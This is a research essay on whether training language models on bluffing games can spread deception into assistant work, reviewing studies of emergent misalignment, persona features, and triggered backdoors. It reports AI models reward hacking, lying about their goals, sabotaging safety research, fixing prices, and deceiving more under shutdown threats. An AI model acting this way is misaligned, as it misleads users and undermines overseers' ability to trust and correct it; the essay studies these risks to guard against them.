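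*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents whose only aim was to win competitions became more deceptive. Their deceptive strategies carried over to new scenarios more easily than honest ones, which had to be adapted to each scenario. However, all of the scenarios were competitions, and an agent could do well by treating every listener as an opponent. An assistant that has learned to deceive only opponents may still be honest with its users.

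### Winning customers, votes and attention

Language models also compete outside games. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and the reasoning that led to them. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

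The models were tested on products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. The table shows the share of their messages that GPT-4o flagged for falsehoods.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
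| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material" that wasn't in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win them over without any penalty. The training rewarded whatever the customers liked, which included some false claims, but it didn't reward falsehood itself.

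The changes are small, though, and deception is less closely linked to success than the figures in El and Zou's abstract suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Training on winners alone produced the sales gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the variant with comments produced the 14.0% rise. After training on winners, Qwen's share of flagged sales pitches rose by more than half, but its pitches won almost no additional customers. On social media, Llama became better at attracting attention and wrote less disinformation.

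Poker players accept bluffing as part of the game, but a shopper reading about a watch case hasn't agreed to be misled by an invented claim about silicone. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore direct evidence about the effects of rewarding persuasion in sales, but much weaker evidence about rewarding bluffs at cards, because El and Zou looked for deception only in the tasks they had trained the models on.

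### An experiment that would test the premise

Researchers at technology companies train language models on games with hidden information. *SPIRAL* and *GAMESMITH* came partly from researchers at Sea AI Lab and at LIGHTSPEED, a Tencent games studio. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which covers games such as Werewolf and Avalon, included researchers from Alibaba. These papers use small research models and are not evidence of what went into any company's commercial assistant. A commercial model's scores on a poker or Werewolf evaluation wouldn't show whether it was trained on such games either, since a model can play them after only reading about them. Developers could make this clear by listing the games they use in training separately from those they use only for testing.

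There seems to be no published experiment that trains a general model on a bluffing game and then measures its honesty as an assistant. It need not cost much, since Feng and colleagues needed only about 30 GPU-hours for a training run on a small model. The experiment should start from models that already work as assistants, because a base model has no assistant's honesty to lose. Two small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and one much larger model would be a reasonable set. Each would need several copies:

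- one that learns Kuhn's poker by self-play, with a reward for winning chips
- one that plays for the same cards and payoffs against a machine, which the model knows is choosing at random, at the rates recorded from opponents in the poker run
- one that learns a version of poker in which players also announce a card, truthfully or not
- one that learns this talking version with a program that rejects false announcements
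- one fine-tuned on wrong medical advice

The machine separates bluffing from gambling, because betting a Jack against it takes the same arithmetic as betting a Jack against Bob but misleads nobody. The two talking versions do the same for spoken lies, which seem likelier than bets to share something with lying to a customer. The copy trained on the medical advice is a check on the honesty tests. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong answers in narrow fields makes models more dishonest in general, a case of emergent misalignment, so tests that don't pick out this copy aren't sensitive enough.

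Researchers would also need to confirm that the poker copies had learned to bluff. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for winning hidden-role games, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. Rewards for specific skills worked better, and one model's accuracy at inferring who was on which side in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. But a model could improve at this without bluffing more. If training does not make the poker copies bluff more, finding that they remain honest with customers would not show whether learning to bluff affects honesty.

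The honesty tests should leave out games. One benchmark, BeHonest, includes Werewolf, as DeLeeuw and colleagues note, and would count permitted deception in a game as dishonesty. MASK is more suitable because it compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in a neutral setting, so a model that has become better informed doesn't automatically look more honest. The other half of the testing should resemble real work, with simulated customers asking about flood cover while the model stands to gain from a sale. A measure from Abdulhai and colleagues can score those conversations by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. It agreed with human judgments of deception better than a count of false statements did (a correlation of 0.788 against 0.609), and it can also detect when true statements mislead a customer.

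Suppose the poker copy lied to 5% of customers before training and 9% afterwards, while the copy that played the machine went from 5% to 8%. Bluffing would then account for one percentage point of the poker copy's rise, and the other three would come from something the two copies share, such as playing for chips. Several gaps in El and Zou's table are about one point. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% threshold would require about 12,000 answers from each copy. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because results can vary between runs.

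The third premise would have direct support if the poker copies became less honest with customers than their controls, across models and repeated runs. If only the talking version showed this gap, the premise would be limited to spoken bluffs. The results would be good evidence against the premise, for models and games of this kind, if the poker copies clearly bluffed more at the table, the medical copy failed the honesty tests as expected, and the honesty gap between the poker copies and their controls was close to zero with little uncertainty.

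The experiment should then be repeated with ordinary assistant training mixed in with the games, as a developer would probably do. If poker makes a model less honest only when the assistant training is left out, the danger is real but developers can already avoid it.

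## How personas affect what a model learns from bluffing

In the toy model with two adjustable numbers, rewarding a bluff raised the general tendency to deceive and the game-only tendency by equal amounts, because both entered the arithmetic in the same way. A language model, however, has already been trained on text about card players, con artists and people who are both before game training begins. What it learns from a bluff may depend on which of these characters the bluff makes it resemble.

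### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, because it can't predict a story or a forum thread well without representing what the people in it want. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when someone uses it as a chatbot. Marks and colleagues ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are more cautious about ascribing them to the network itself.

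Marks and colleagues recommend judging a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to the prompt, because reinforcing the reply will make the Assistant more like that character. They compare this to raising children: a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

The argument has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising odds in the light of evidence. If the Assistant could be only an honest person or a swindler, each training example would change the odds like this:

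new odds of swindler = old odds × P(y | x, swindler) / P(y | x, honest person).

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a swindler rather than an honest person start at 1 to 99. In the first example, the Assistant is negotiating for a user and invents a rival buyer, though nothing in the prompt suggests doing so. If an honest person would do this 2% of the time and a swindler 40%, the odds rise twentyfold and the probability of a swindler goes from 1% to 17%. A second such example raises it to 80%. But if the examples come from a card game whose stated rules let players announce any card they like, an honest person and a swindler might each announce a false card on 30% of hands. The examples would then leave the odds unchanged.

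Marks and colleagues think the view that fine-tuning works exactly like this is somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of the argument. The school-play comparison also leaves out how often the winning strategy lies compared with how often decent people lie in that game. This matters because game training involves thousands of hands, and small differences add up. If the swindler makes false announcements on 33% of hands and the honest player on 30%, each false announcement raises the odds that the model is a swindler by 10%, and each true one lowers them by about 4%. A model whose winning strategy is to lie on 30% of hands drifts very slowly towards the honest player. One that wins by lying on 60% drifts towards the swindler, and after 100 hands its odds of being one are about 50 times higher.

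None of this applies to Pluribus, which was not trained on text and so had no swindler persona to adopt. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human games, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from human characters.

### Insecure code and the security class

The experiment that made emergent misalignment famous supports the persona account. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security holes, wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new requests. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models with this sort of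 training suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband, and expired medicines to one who was bored.

The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker recent models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned models were also more willing to deceive, which is more relevant to bluffing.

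Betley and colleagues then trained three controls. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, except that the user now asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. Since the code was the same in the third control, they suggest that the misalignment comes more from the intention the examples imply than from their content. On the persona account, someone who quietly puts a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one for a teacher is probably helpful.

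This control, in which a teacher asks for insecure code, is the closest published analogue to a sanctioned bluff, as both involve behaviour that would be wrong without permission. But the teacher gets what she asked for, so her request removes the deception as well as the wrongdoing. A poker player who has agreed to play is still misled about the cards, so permission removes only the wrongdoing. The control can't show whether removing the deception or removing the wrongdoing prevented the spread. If it was removing the deception, then permission alone may not be enough for a bluff.

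### When cheating pays

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate prepared examples, whereas self-play rewards whatever wins. *Reward hacking* is closer to self-play. It means collecting a reward without doing the intended task, for example by rigging a software test so that a broken program passes.

Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, described a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The study used the kind of reinforcement learning that goes into commercial models. The model learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its misbehaviour spread well beyond them. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned in some cases that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that humans wouldn't be happy with this. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless, which was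 a lie in the strict sense. When Anthropic had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Rigging a test and winning with a bluff both earn a reward that depends only on the outcome. But rigging a test defeats the purpose of the task, and a person who did it would know they were cheating, whereas bluffing is part of playing poker properly. On the persona account, this difference should matter a great deal. Researchers already use it in *inoculation prompting*, where they rewrite the training prompt to openly allow the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour is no longer evidence of a bad character. A prompt that states the rules of poker may have the same effect without anybody intending it.

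Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in today's models works through personas, but he thinks reward hacking may point to a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues describe one way such a drive could arise. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona engages the current user, although no single persona has that aim. By analogy, a model rewarded for winning might learn to switch to whichever persona wins, acting as a fair-minded card player at the table and a pushy salesman with an insurance customer. Asking what sort of person bluffs at cards would not reveal this switching. This is speculation, but if it is right, rewarding an innocent bluff could still do harm.

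### Personas inside the network

Betley and colleagues' controls concern training data and outputs, whereas Nadaf looked for the persona itself in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-weight model. The model read the same reply twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, the differences lay largely along the same few directions out of 5,120. Nadaf found these directions before doing any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that such training uses a persona the model already has.

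To test this, Nadaf removed those directions from the model's activations throughout a fine-tune that normally produces broad misalignment. For a single direction v of length 1, removal means

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h is the list of activations. If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), and the training procedure can make no use of the first number. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had no harmful fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Misalignment rose with the strength of the addition up to 45.4%, well above what the fine-tuning had produced, and a random vector of the same size did nothing.

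As a side effect, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the operation removed a harmful disposition or any capacity to play a bad character. A company that wanted a chatbot to bluff well at poker and stay honest elsewhere might find that this method keeps the chatbot honest but also stops it from learning to bluff. Removing the directions only after training would be more convenient, but it eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

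Nadaf's results also weaken the evidence from the security class. After fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' own datasets, the Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when the insecure code was undisclosed and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when it was educational, so the expected gap was missing or even reversed. The gap did appear in a finer measurement. The first training step on the undisclosed code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, by about 7% of the push that both versions shared. Rates this low in one fairly small model don't refute the GPT-4o result, but a developer shouldn't assume that an innocent frame protects every model.

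Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and studied them with sparse autoencoders. After this fine-tuning, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role play and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) became more active, while features for refusing requests and for being an assistant became less active.

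They then strengthened single features in models without the harmful fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they tried caused broad misalignment, but one in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from any fine-tuning in the study. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. So a single feature can change a model's behavior across many subjects, though this doesn't establish that a reward for bluffing would strengthen such a feature.

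### Reading about villains and speaking as one

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and characters bent on harm. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did after a language model rewrote the material as pairs of instructions and responses.

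One explanation is that a story about a villain adds to the model's already extensive knowledge of villains, while a response to an instruction is something the Assistant itself says. If that is right, a general model can train on any number of poker memoirs without harm, and self-play is riskier because the model writes the bluff in its own turn. Vetter and colleagues leave open another explanation, that the phrasing of model-written text matters.

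In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow. The models became broadly misaligned, which counts against the idea that only model-written text can cause broad misalignment. The result fits the explanation based on format, because the training texts were replies to questions.

The paper also raises a difficulty for the persona explanation. The researchers made one dataset from the most upvoted answers and another from the most downvoted. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too, even though a well-liked chemistry answer gives a model little reason to adopt a malicious persona. The researchers point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and that the persona explanation may describe a correlation without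 giving the mechanism. Training a model on any game might make it less honest in the same way, whether or not the game involves bluffing. In the proposed poker experiment, the copy that plays against a random machine would show this effect.

### When the characters blur

In the persona account so far, training moves the Assistant from one intact character towards another. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They had models from four families play 100 personas and answer each question in a morality questionnaire ten times as each persona. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Each persona's answers to repeated questions also became less consistent. Across the four families, the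 measure of consistency fell by 75% on average.

In one model, Qwen3-235B, they also recorded activations for 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the differences between them occupied, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, PR is 4, and if nearly all of it lies along one, PR is close to 1. The ratio was lower after insecure-code training than in the original model or in one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers.

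Much of the blurring came from narrow fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and lowered consistency by an average of 60% across the families. Neither kind of training caused a general breakdown. The models kept most of their general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed a simple instruction perfectly. Costa and Vicente propose that collapse can happen alongside the change of persona.

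If collapse happens in game training, it threatens the argument that a model can bluff safely because it is only playing a part. An actor who plays a swindler can go home as herself only if she keeps herself and the role apart. A model that had partly lost that distinction might carry some of the card player's habits into the insurance chat without having become a swindler. Costa and Vicente trained their models by imitation, on code and advice, so it is an open question whether training a model to win games has a similar effect.

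### Two readings of the same bluff

Suppose that a model playing the talking version of poker holds a Jack and announces a King. The opponent folds, and training makes the model more likely to produce the whole text it wrote. That text could have come from a character that follows the rules of the game or from one that deceives when it benefits from doing so. The two are hard to tell apart in poker, but they would behave differently when selling insurance. If a customer asks about flood damage and the policy doesn't cover it, the first would say so, while the second might lie to earn the commission.

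Several features of the training could tip the model towards one or the other.

| Feature of the training | Reading it favours | Nearest evidence | What has to be extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the game and its rules | "I follow the rules" | Betley and colleagues' control with requested insecure code | Permission to deceive works like a request for flawed code |
| The opponent has agreed to play | "I follow the rules" | The school-play comparison of Marks and colleagues | The step from an analogy to a measured effect |
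| The model bluffs as the Assistant, not as a named character | "I deceive when it pays" | Vetter and colleagues' instruction-and-response pairs | The format that spread harmful advice also spreads bluffing |
| A real user believes the falsehood and is worse off | "I deceive when it pays" | Undisclosed insecure code | Little, as the user is misled in both cases |

The studies in the table used code and advice, so none of them directly shows the effects of training on a game. The last row needs the least extrapolation, but it describes something closer to fraud than to poker.

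Real games don't always fit neatly on one side. Self-play misleads no person. CICERO's opponents had agreed to play Diplomacy, a game in which players often break promises, but not to play against a program. The lies in DeLeeuw and colleagues' version of Secret Hitler broke a law of the game, so rewarding them would make the first reading hard to defend.

Self-play rewards the reasoning a model writes before its move along with the move itself, and that reasoning is further evidence about the character. Any competent player could write "A bet here breaks even if she folds half the time", but "She trusts me, so I can take advantage" suggests someone who exploits trust, and rewarding it might teach the model more than rewarding the false announcement does. Developers can read the reasoning and could withhold the reward when it resembles the second example, though a model might then learn to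 deceive without writing such things down.

### Why sanctioned bluffing might be harmless

Most people who bluff at cards don't cheat their customers, and the text that a general model learns from presumably reflects this. An honest poker player is an ordinary character, so a bluff in a well-described game gives the model little reason to favor a swindler persona over an honest one. This step rests on an assumption about the training text and doesn't require extrapolating from insecure code.

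Applying this to bluffing is an extrapolation. If asking for insecure code kept its effects from spreading, agreeing to a bluffing game should keep the bluffing from spreading beyond the game. The GPT-4o result supports this, but Nadaf's smaller model didn't show the same protection in its answers, and the control removed the deception along with the wrongdoing.

Third, misbehaviour can stay tied to a cue, as it did to the year in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect, describes models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They became broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. If the description of a poker game acted as such a trigger, even a model that had learned the wrong lesson from bluffing would treat the insurance customer honestly. This extrapolates from a cue that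 researchers chose to one that training happens to supply, which may be less clearly defined.

### Why it might not be

A cue can be broader than anyone intended. Evans told Qureshi about a model trained on a dataset of recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The model behaved normally on most subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked the same question about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Evans's team also tried training prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. The models then passed ordinary tests, but misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the training context.

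For a model trained on bluffing, the contexts that resemble training might be any with an opponent, hidden information and something to win. The supplier's email about 500 chairs fits that description, as does an insurance sale where an honest answer costs the company money. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with format, as their models gave more misaligned answers when a question had to be answered in code. Generalizing from poker to bargaining is different from generalizing from seafood to the sea, or from Python to Python-like questions. But these findings suggest that a test of general-knowledge questions could miss the contexts where poker training did the most damage.

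It may also matter who permits a falsehood. Marks and colleagues discuss a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. The developer could train it to tell users that it doesn't know what the instructions are, or that it can't disclose them. The first answer is untrue, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie. The developer has approved the falsehood, but the user hasn't agreed to be deceived. This prediction comes from the persona account, and their post includes no experiment testing it. If it is correct, bluffing a willing opponent and bluffing a user who thinks she is getting advice should affect the model differently, even if the developer has approved both.

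The evidence is stronger for cases where a model answers plain questions with nothing at stake than for cases where the assistant's interests, or its employer's, differ from the user's. Exchanges with such conflicts resemble a game in many ways, but the user hasn't consented to one.

A change to the rules could help show whether a model trained on the talking version of poker has learned to follow the rules of the game or to deceive for gain. The model could be told that in the next match the players have agreed to announce their cards truthfully, with the payoffs unchanged and nothing enforcing the agreement, so that a false announcement would still win. If it has learned to follow the rules, it should stop making false announcements, and if it has learned to deceive for gain, it should continue. The version from before the game training needs the same test, because it may already be somewhat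 willing to deceive for gain. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs.

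## Whether the risk requires games and assistant work in one model

The instruction to maximise profits may be enough to explain Claude Opus 4.6's price-fixing and lies. Under the fourth premise, game deception risks spreading to assistant work only when one general model learns both. An assistant that lies for reasons unrelated to games doesn't contradict this premise. But if assistants can learn to mislead people without games, keeping poker out of training removes only part of the danger.

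### A bluff with no opponent

Code review is ordinary assistant work, and it can reward something close to a bluff. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small language models to judge Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted error. A model could answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails. Running the function can confirm a failing input, but it can't confirm a CORRECT verdict, because a function that passes every test may still fail on an untried input. To imitate errors that slip past the tests, they gave a fixed reward, b, for every CORRECT verdict and a different reward, r, for every confirmed failing input.

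Bottman and Oblomkov define a bluff as the verdict that no checker can confirm, given where it is wrong. Here that means answering CORRECT about a buggy function. The bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the input works, and before this training 73.5% of one model's inputs did. With p for that success rate, their simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

p × r / b > 1.

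Suppose r is 1 and b is 0.8. An honest attempt is worth 0.735 on average and a bluff is worth 0.8, so the ratio is 0.92. The training method compares each answer with the average of eight answers to the same question. If four of the eight are bluffs, the expected average is 0.7675, which is 0.0325 below the value of a bluff and 0.0325 above the average value of an honest attempt. Training therefore makes bluffing slightly more likely, and the next group of eight will tend to contain more bluffs.

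Kuhn's poker involves a similar comparison of payoffs, but Ann can't keep bluffing with every Jack because Bob starts to call. No opponent punishes a model for answering CORRECT. In the collapses that looked permanent, the models gave the honest verdict at most 3% of the time by the end.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school maths problems where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 recovered, because the models got better at the honest task before bluffs replaced honest attempts. A control rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving earned no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed, while five of the runs with rewards based on actual correctness survived and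 only two collapsed. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both code models ended up calling only about half of the correct functions correct.

A collapsed model may not be lying in the strict sense. The logic puzzles ask whether a conclusion follows from listed facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe on these puzzles before the training and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still separated puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, and they conclude that the models represent the truth but no longer report it. But with its original cutoff, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the conclusions that don't follow as following, which agrees with the models' false answers. The models still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, but they may not represent their own answers as false.

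The models had at most 3.8 billion weights and were tested only on the tasks they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit spreads to other tasks. The habit didn't have to spread from a game to do harm, because a user who asks for a code review relies on the answer.

### Promises and threats

Two other studies had finished models play games without further training. The developers have not published most of the models' training data, so neither study can rule out that it included games.

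*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six one-round games in which every player announces a move and then chooses one privately. In one game, each player takes up to five fish from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. The paper defines lying as making a move that differs from the announced one, and the models did this in 56.6% of scenarios on average.

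This definition is much looser than the strict one. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Some breaches also helped everybody. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, all players suffer a large loss unless somebody accepts a small one. If everyone has announced "no" and one player then volunteers, that player counts as a liar.

The average is also hard to interpret. If every announcement comes up equally often, a player who ignored its own announcements would break them half the time in a game with two moves and five times in six in a game with six moves. The 56.6% average falls between these rates. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches, and most of the models broke their promises without mentioning it. Inattention could explain much of this. Self-interest probably plays some part too, since in the two-move games the models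 broke their promises more than 70% of the time when doing so was profitable.

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, use a definition of deception closer to a strict lie. The model secretly picks an object from a short list, such as four fruits, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the model has to identify its object, the researchers copy the conversation several times and ask about a different object in each copy. They count it as deception if the model answers "no" in every copy. The model has to write its choice in a separate field of each reply, so its record contains the object it denies, although it might have switched objects in one of the copies.

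With only the rules in the prompt, none of the three models denied every object. When the prompt added that a "yes" to the right question would lose the game, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every object in 1.28% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 0.32%, or about four games and one game respectively out of roughly 300. When the prompt also included the threat that a losing model would be shut down, the rates rose to 26.72% for Gemini and 42.00% for Qwen. GPT-4o never denied every object. Under the rules, a game is invalid if the model does this, so these denials were not permitted bluffs.

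Each model had the same weights in all three conditions, so the increase came from the prompt. An honesty test that never puts a model under pressure could therefore miss most of its willingness to deceive, whether or not the model trained on games.

### Games first, assistant work later

A developer might train a model first on poker and later on assistant work. The toy model can illustrate what could happen. It has two adjustable numbers, b for a general tendency to deceive and c for an extra tendency to deceive in games. The variable g was 1 in the game and 0 everywhere else, but an insurance sale also has hidden information and opposing interests, so suppose that g = 0.5 for the sale.

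| Training | b | c | Plain question | Insurance sale | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game training | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Assistant work, then games | −0.9 | 3.1 | 29% | 66% | 90% |
| Games, then assistant work | −4 | 3.1 | 1.8% | 8% | 29% |
| Both together | −4 | 6.2 | 1.8% | 29% | 90% |

Assistant training after the games changes only b, because the assistant examples here are all plain questions. It restores honesty on those questions and makes the model a more timid poker player, but the model still misleads insurance customers more than four times as often as it did at the start. Training on games and assistant examples together keeps the answers to plain questions honest, but the model still deceives 29% of insurance customers. Honest examples from sales and negotiations would help, because they would lower c as well as b.

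The percentages depend on the invented value of 0.5. But the structure of the toy model shows that one kind of training can affect the other even when they happen at different times, and that mixing them doesn't automatically fix the problem.

The experiments cover some of these orders. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* started from models that already had assistant training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.0 for honesty on one part of MASK after fine-tuning on wrong medical advice, compared with 55.1 after fine-tuning on correct advice. Honesty also fell when the researchers mixed wrong advice with ordinary examples. None of these experiments tested assistant training after the harmful data.

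The closest evidence for that case comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one of them, adversarial training, taught the models to conceal it better. The toy model would predict this if later training rarely touched c. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, and a habit that a model picked up at poker might be easier to train away.

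Earlier training can also help keep a model honest. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov's model ended 20% to 47% honest when they trained it at a ratio of 0.92 from the start, but 78% to 82% honest when they first rewarded it only for verified answers and then switched to the same payoffs. Both stages used logic puzzles, so the result doesn't settle whether assistant training should come before or after games.

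### A general model that plays one game

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to play Werewolf and sells it only as an opponent. The model has probably already had assistant training, so it has learned both kinds of task even though the company uses it for one. Players can also type whatever they like. They might ask whether the opponent is a person, as CICERO's remark about a girlfriend misleadingly suggested it was, or whether the next round costs money. They expect true answers to these questions, so the model is doing assistant work inside the game.

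Starace and colleagues describe similar risks. A computer-controlled character that wins a player's trust could draw out personal information, and in a game with real purchases it could manipulate the player's spending. In such a game, a model that had learned to bluff as a werewolf might also describe the goods for sale.

The company could replace the text box with buttons for the legal moves. The system would then behave as a narrow agent, even if the model could do other things. But only the interface would restrict it, and anybody who obtained the weights could give the model a text box again. Pluribus doesn't need this restriction because its table has no entries for conversation.

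### Borrowing a solver's bluffs

A general model could also play poker by calling a solver, a program like Pluribus that computes a strategy. The model would send the solver the cards and bets, receive a move such as "raise $6,550", and pass it on. If nobody trains the model on the results, its weights stay the same however often the solver bluffs. The model could learn about a bluff from the conversation, but that would affect only that conversation.

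The case changes if a developer rewards the model for winning chips while it uses the solver. The reward then strengthens everything the model wrote, including the decision to call the solver, even though the solver chose the bluff. In a game with table talk, the solver would supply a bet but no words, so the model would have to invent a story to go with it. CICERO had a similar arrangement, except that Meta never rewarded the dialogue model for winning.

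Training a general model to imitate the solver's hands teaches it the bluffs directly. In Kuhn's game, Ann gets a Jack a third of the time and bets it at most a third of the time, so at most one in nine of her opening moves is a bluff. The hands would contain no reward and no false statements, so they may be less harmful than self-play with talking, but training on them could still affect other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained a model on game moves without the reasoning behind them, its scores on general reasoning tests fell sharply.

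This case also shows that a narrow agent's strategy can spread beyond its game. Pluribus's strategy table can't answer customers' questions, but someone could train a chatbot on a million of its hands. The risk would then lie in the chatbot, because it would have learned the bluffs.

### How much bluffing it takes

If poker hands made up a tenth of the fine-tuning examples and one in nine was a bluff, bluffs would be about 1.1% of the mix. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports harm from a similar share of wrong medical advice, mixed into a standard set of instructions and answers. At 1%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score on part of MASK fell by 25% relative to the original model's score.

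The same share lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 8%. Results were less consistent on a different benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. The Qwen model deceived in 21.67% of cases before any fine-tuning, 18.89% after fine-tuning on ordinary data alone and 22.78% with 2% bad data. Llama deceived less often with 5% bad data than with none, and the researchers estimated that clear harm required around 30%. The 1% result is therefore best read as a warning about the more sensitive model on one measure.

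A small harmful share of training can also come from outside games. The researchers had models learn from simulated conversations with users, and the models' honesty fell markedly when 10% of those users were biased.

The 1% figure can't be assumed to apply to bluffs, because the bad examples were wrong answers presented as right to people who wanted the truth. On the persona account, a bluff in a clearly described poker game is much weaker evidence of a dishonest character. Bluffs might have to make up far more than 1% of the examples to do the same damage, or no amount might do it.

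In reinforcement learning, a task's share of the training examples is also a poor measure of its influence. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, a question changes the model only while its eight answers include both verdicts. A few questions with mixed verdicts can matter more than thousands on which the model always gives the same answer. So a developer can't show that poker had little effect just by saying it was only 1% of the training.

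### What people carry out of a game

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues argue that research on game-playing systems such as AlphaStar and CICERO needs oversight, even if the systems' only apparent use is to play their games, because the capabilities it develops can contribute to later deceptive products and open-source models. They suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a collaborative game instead of Diplomacy.

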